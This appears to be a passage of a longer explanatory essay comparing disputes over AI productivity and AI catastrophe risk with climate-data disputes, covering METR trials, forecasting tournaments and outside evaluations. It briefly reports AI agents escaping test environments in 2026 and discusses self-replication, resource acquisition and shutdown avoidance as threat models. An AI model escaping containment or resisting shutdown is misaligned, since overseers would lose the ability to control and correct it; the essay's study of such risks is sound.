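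For the returning programmers, the change since the first trial is a little over two standard errors if both ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which is significant by the standard applied earlier to temperature trends. But Becker and his colleagues called the new data only very weak evidence about how much AI now helps, because of which programmers and tasks had dropped out of the trial.

Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

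Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. Using AI for all ten would save 1.5 hours, or 15%. If the programmer leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving, however carefully they randomise the other seven.

Becker and his colleagues therefore think the true gain was probably larger than the one they measured. They also distrusted some of the recorded times, because programmers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, struggled to report how long each task took. The first trial may have had a milder form of the selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that he had held back important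 or daunting tasks from the study in case he had to do them without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% in different contexts. When its author deliberately chose high values to allow for the missing tasks and people, the overall speed-up was 20%. This shows how much the selection of tasks and people might affect the result, but the missing tasks can't be recovered from the data.

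METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot with a different design. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, so participants had less reason to drop out, and they could not choose their tasks. But the pilot only compared two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

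### More code, few more products

Records of what programmers produce avoid the problem of withheld tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 users of GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not. Commits (saved changes to a program) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once programmers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work alone. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately but total use did not.

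The three economists explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the two must be used in fixed proportions. If AI and human work have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

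Both inputs start at 1. If the AI input grows to 2.8, as commits did, and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI would raise it by 26%. The weights are invented, so it is partly luck that the result is close to the measured 30%, but the formula shows how a very large gain in one stage of the work can go with only a small gain overall.

A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar pattern in different data. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they examined records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and commits by 20%, but the speed at which teams completed tracked tasks and features did not change significantly. New code took 49% longer to get from submission to acceptance, mainly because people had to review it.

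Review was also the bottleneck at a company that required its developers to double their output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) found that the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company therefore kept up partly by having people check less of the code. The threefold increase in pull requests reflects a threefold increase in productivity only if AI reviews catch as many mistakes as human reviews, which a count of pull requests can't show.

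In these studies, unlike in the trials, programmers and companies chose when to adopt AI, so early adopters might have increased their output anyway. Comparing similar programmers reduces this problem but can't account for differences the researchers did not observe.

### Time horizons

METR is best known for the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works on it.

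People often misread METR's time horizon measure. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports METR's result for the company's Mythos Preview model as meaning that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours. That was also about the longest horizon METR could measure with its tasks at the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks in the company's researchers' own work that would take a person two to four hours. That would put the 50% horizon at roughly two to four hours, far below 16. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

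In his November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He argues that test designers prefer tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

The modest success rates OpenAI reported support him better than their growth does. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete with a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If that length doubles every four months, as METR's chart has suggested, it should have grown by a factor of about 3.4. OpenAI's figures are too coarse to show whether its agents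 fell short of that.

METR's own newer tests support part of Naam's criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

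The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of ability. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, its estimate of the recent rate of progress rose considerably. The satellite records differed because of the same kind of structural uncertainty, but here a single group found it by changing its own method.

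### The pace inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

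The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty, the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR reported the uncertainty from this assumption alongside its main estimate, whereas UAH and RSS had published ranges that left out this kind of uncertainty.

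The baseline is also open to question, because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Karl's and Fyfe's teams had the same difficulty with the supposed slowdown in global warming. The estimate depends, too, on which models it includes. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at about 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

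METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. In informal polls, however, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The employees were also estimating their own productivity, and a company's progress can still depend on slower steps such as training runs.

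In August, before METR's assessment, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public version understated the acceleration.

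The public wording, "not yet 2", was more definite than the evidence allowed, because the estimate was 1.97 with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

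### Which checks exist

AI researchers already use some of the procedures that worked in climate science. METR gives the same tasks to people and to many models, removes faulty tasks and publishes its revisions. Its researchers found the fault in their own follow-up trial, as Willis did with his ocean data, and released the data from both trials. Replication works best for records of output, where Demirer's team and the Harvard researchers used different data and both found that most of the extra code did not become finished products.

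Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a small staff survey, and an outside review by METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because other evidence had appeared since.

Outside researchers have much less access to raw data on AI systems than they had in the satellite dispute. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger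 METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means that no rival group can reprocess Anthropic's raw data the way RSS reprocessed the satellite readings. METR also did not test the unreleased models itself.

There is also no second group with its own method. METR produces the time horizons, ran both trials and made the only outside assessment of Anthropic's pace. Thomas Kwa, who helped create the time horizon, has tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much code they produce, and he notes that colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. But disagreement among colleagues is a poor substitute for a rival group. OpenAI's figures are no substitute either, because they concern a different company's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI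 research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI itself thinks AI companies should have to report such measurements.

UAH and RSS could repeatedly reprocess the same satellite readings from 1979, but AI tools and the people who use them change within months. When METR's two trials produced different results, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from better tools and how much from the changed selection of tasks and programmers. Repeating the first trial today would require experienced programmers willing to work without AI, and METR has already found them hard to recruit.

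## Disagreement about AI catastrophe and the attempts to settle it

Researchers who disagree about how much AI speeds up programming can run another trial, but nobody can run a trial on whether AI will kill a large part of humanity, so people argue from forecasts, theory and tests of present systems. Some well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophe that ends or cripples civilisation this century at one in five or more, and others put it at about one in a thousand. In two projects, researchers brought people with such opposing views together and measured how much their estimates changed.

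### The disagreement in numbers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well over short periods. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

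These figures are less reliable than they look. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey the institute published in 2023, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another.

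The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

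| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same survey asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both expected serious accidents, but in 2022 they disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone.

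Surveys with other definitions give very different figures. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A summary of the study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. That is higher than the 62% that the other panel gave to a less severe event over a quarter of a century. The risks overlap, and intangible harm is hard to compare with deaths, so the two panels do not strictly contradict each other. But expert estimates of AI catastrophe are hard to interpret without knowing which experts were surveyed and what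 they were asked.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study meant to test their disagreement. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, all experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

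The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which machines permanently ran the world but kept billions of people alive in reasonable comfort would not count.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
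|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The fall in the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 20% is only weak evidence that the arguments were persuasive. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

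Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out an important claim. The concerned group had begun its own summary by saying that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

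The two groups expected much the same technology but disagreed about what would follow from it: how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would still be difficult for such a system, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in podcast debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under that scheme, the two groups' main differences were mostly causal, and experts can have such differences even when they agree on every current fact about AI.

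The groups' answers were closer when the question was broader. The bad outcomes in the last row of the table include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics thought such outcomes fairly likely over a thousand years, while the concerned group thought most of the risk would come before 2100.

### Looking for a question that would divide them

The project mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics did not find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive, but said a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The concerned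 group said that years of progress without such a finding would reassure them.

Rosenberg and his colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or about 5%. Questions about progress on many AI abilities and about AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The strongest cruxes for the concerned group were about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and the strongest for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

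The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, must average out to today's estimate, since otherwise the forecaster should already have changed it. In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both are waiting to learn whether evaluators find a dangerous ability by 2030.

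| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic who agrees on the odds | Sceptic who thinks the finding unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Risk estimate if it happens | 35% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Average gap afterwards, in points (now 24) | – | 24 | 22.5 by the concerned forecaster's odds, 14 by the sceptic's |

In the second column, the two forecasters agree about how likely the finding is. A positive answer would widen the gap between them and a negative one would narrow it, and these effects cancel, so the average gap after the answer is the same as before. Unless the answer could reverse which of them has the higher estimate, they can expect the gap to shrink only if they disagree about what will happen in the near future. In the third column they do, and each expects the gap to narrow.

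In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction, so few forecastable questions could bring their views much closer. The institute also argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less.

This applies to averages, and an event that both sides thought very unlikely could still change their views a lot. The institute wants to look for such "red and green flags". Better questions also seem possible. In a related project, interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced questions for 2030. Eight superforecasters judged these to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

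One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and his colleagues think this is most likely because people trust their peers to notice new evidence. That is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, nobody responds to the evidence itself.

Readers drew opposite lessons from the results. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. He added that people who work on AI safety have a reason to overrate the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Another thought the format favoured the sceptics, who could point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe had ever happened, while the concerned group had to explain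 step by step why the future would be different.

Small changes in belief are not unique to the AI debate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars in many such projects said afterwards. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but like the AI participants, they often came away with a more detailed picture of the problem.

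### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, so its estimate that the best crux will close a twentieth of the gap is untested. Several times in 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and into other people's computer systems. This is some of the behaviour the METR question describes, but the escapes do not show that a system can replicate, support itself and resist shutdown.

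The wording could also leave people who have waited years for the answer arguing about whether it had arrived. Avoiding shutdown could mean paying for copies on several cloud services, so that the others take over when someone switches one off, or it could mean breaking into secured private data centres, which is much harder. A similar dispute nearly arose over another question. The institute's panel had forecast when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The restriction came after the models' release, so it did not count.

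In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the 38 of the older tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and the experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

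The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so this result supports the concerned side less than it might seem. Experts overestimated progress in green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. On these measures, experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

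The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So people can't yet use forecasting records to decide which side to trust.

On at least one measure, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert gave 2030. But even if superforecasters came to expect faster progress in general, that would do little to narrow the dispute about catastrophe. The experts surveyed in 2026 put the risk about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the two sides in the collaboration ended with estimates more than 160-fold apart.

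### Panels and joint statements

Governments have set up two processes that resemble climate assessments. One produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries backed it. It summarises research on what AI systems can do, their risks and possible safeguards, and makes no policy recommendations. A report like this can establish what the evidence is and record where experts disagree, including about whether people could lose control of AI systems, but it offers no new measurements on that question.

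Bengio has warned that advanced AI could escape human control, which may make him less persuasive as chair to people who think such warnings are exaggerated. The National Research Council's satellite panel of 2000 included Christy and Spencer alongside their main critics, which made it hard for either side to reject the result. The 2006 hockey-stick committee is also a useful model because it rated its confidence in each claim separately. An AI report could do the same, expressing high confidence in its findings about present abilities and very little in any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

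The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The panel can give countries without AI laboratories a common account of the facts, but it cannot make companies hand over data.

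Joint statements by people who disagree take less work and can be more precise. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kills almost everyone. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will spread over decades. That November, members of both teams wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger general systems arrived, and that such systems would not behave like one if they arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open.

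The essay shifted part of the disagreement from what AI is to when a certain kind of AI will arrive, and it gave the two opposing camps some policies in common. It did not settle the date, which would be settled by the arrival of the stronger systems. That arrival is the event that worries the *AI 2027* team, who think there may be little time left by then.

### Evaluators with access

Outside evaluations of AI come closest to the procedures used in the climate disputes, because evaluators can examine the evidence directly. They can determine whether a model has a specific ability, whether a company followed its own rules and, after an incident, what the systems did. METR's findings would also help to answer the question that most reduced the disagreement in the collaboration.

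They can also check a company's statements against its private data, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Kayser-Bril (2026) voices a common suspicion among sceptics in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of 1953, who answered unwelcome evidence by calling for more research. He argues that, for the same purpose, AI companies flood public debate with potential future risks when regulation threatens them. Anthropic's understatement does not fit that pattern well. But a company can exaggerate distant dangers while playing down present ones, and only somebody who has seen its data can tell whether it is doing so.

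An evaluator's verdict covers only the models it examined, at the time it examined them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. Sceptics can take this as support for their view, but worried readers can accept it too and reply that nobody feared those models in particular. Some sceptics may also discount an alarming result from METR because it exists to look for catastrophic risks, while the worried may discount a reassuring one from evaluators whom a company invited in.

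### Why the climate procedures transfer badly

The satellite dispute was about the temperature of a layer of air, which could be measured, and new data came in every month. AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, so there is no comparable record to extend or reprocess. Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence. If someone puts the risk at 20% and spreads it evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, five years without a catastrophe should lower their estimate only to about 19%. A sceptic at 0.12% would hardly change theirs.

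Neither side has a record to use, so each picks a comparison. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Karl's and Fyfe's teams also disagreed about a baseline, but they had thermometer readings to compare.

The link between present tests and future danger is also disputed. Wentz and Schabel could rely on the laws of geometry, which UAH accepted. The nearest thing to such a law in AI is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different aims will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe regard this as almost a matter of logic. Sceptics generally distrust forecasts that rest on several steps of theory, so they need not accept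 it. No test of today's models shows what goals a far more capable model would pursue.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that single probabilities hide this kind of ignorance. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others may have one, the evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star but cannot rule out a chance of 4/6. CSET recommends methods that report both numbers, called belief and plausibility. A sceptic might say that the evidence supports very little risk, and a worried expert that it rules out very little, and both could be right. Reporting both numbers would show how much of the argument is about ignorance, but it would not help reduce that ignorance.

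The data also belong to the companies being studied, which have a commercial interest in the answer, whereas a government agency collected the satellite readings.

### The replies

People who still find the comparison with climate science useful point out that parts of each position can be tested now. Evaluators can measure whether models deceive their users, resist correction or copy themselves, and the results bear on the theory even if they do not prove it. The tournament has shown that forecasters on both sides misjudged AI progress, which is a modest form of correction. Sceptics can answer that even the METR question, one of the best cruxes, was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap, and that accuracy on near-term questions has so far not correlated with any particular view of the long run. The institute leaves open how much the group that does better in 2030 should be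 trusted about the end of the century.

Climate projections also went beyond what had been observed. The early satellite record was too short to test the warming that models projected, and nobody could yet check a projection for 2100. Governments that waited for the satellite and surface records to agree would have waited until 2006. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects forecasts of AI risk because they concern the future. It is a weaker reply to the objection that AI forecasts have no established laws behind them. Christy accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet and argued about how much, whereas opponents on AI risk have no similar shared starting point.

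The most important reply for policy is that waiting for the disagreement to be settled is a choice, and if the worried are right, the decisive evidence may come too late to use. Several of the sceptics also took the risk seriously. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

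Sceptics can say the same about acting early. A rule that delays useful systems also harms people, and they are harder to count. A government that concentrates on extinction may neglect harm that AI is already doing, and if Kayser-Bril is right, that suits the companies. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand can reasonably support testing and disclosure while opposing a halt to development, though many people who worry about catastrophe would call that too little.

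Governments may act before the forecasters settle their disagreement. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, when most of the questions meant to divide the two camps resolve.
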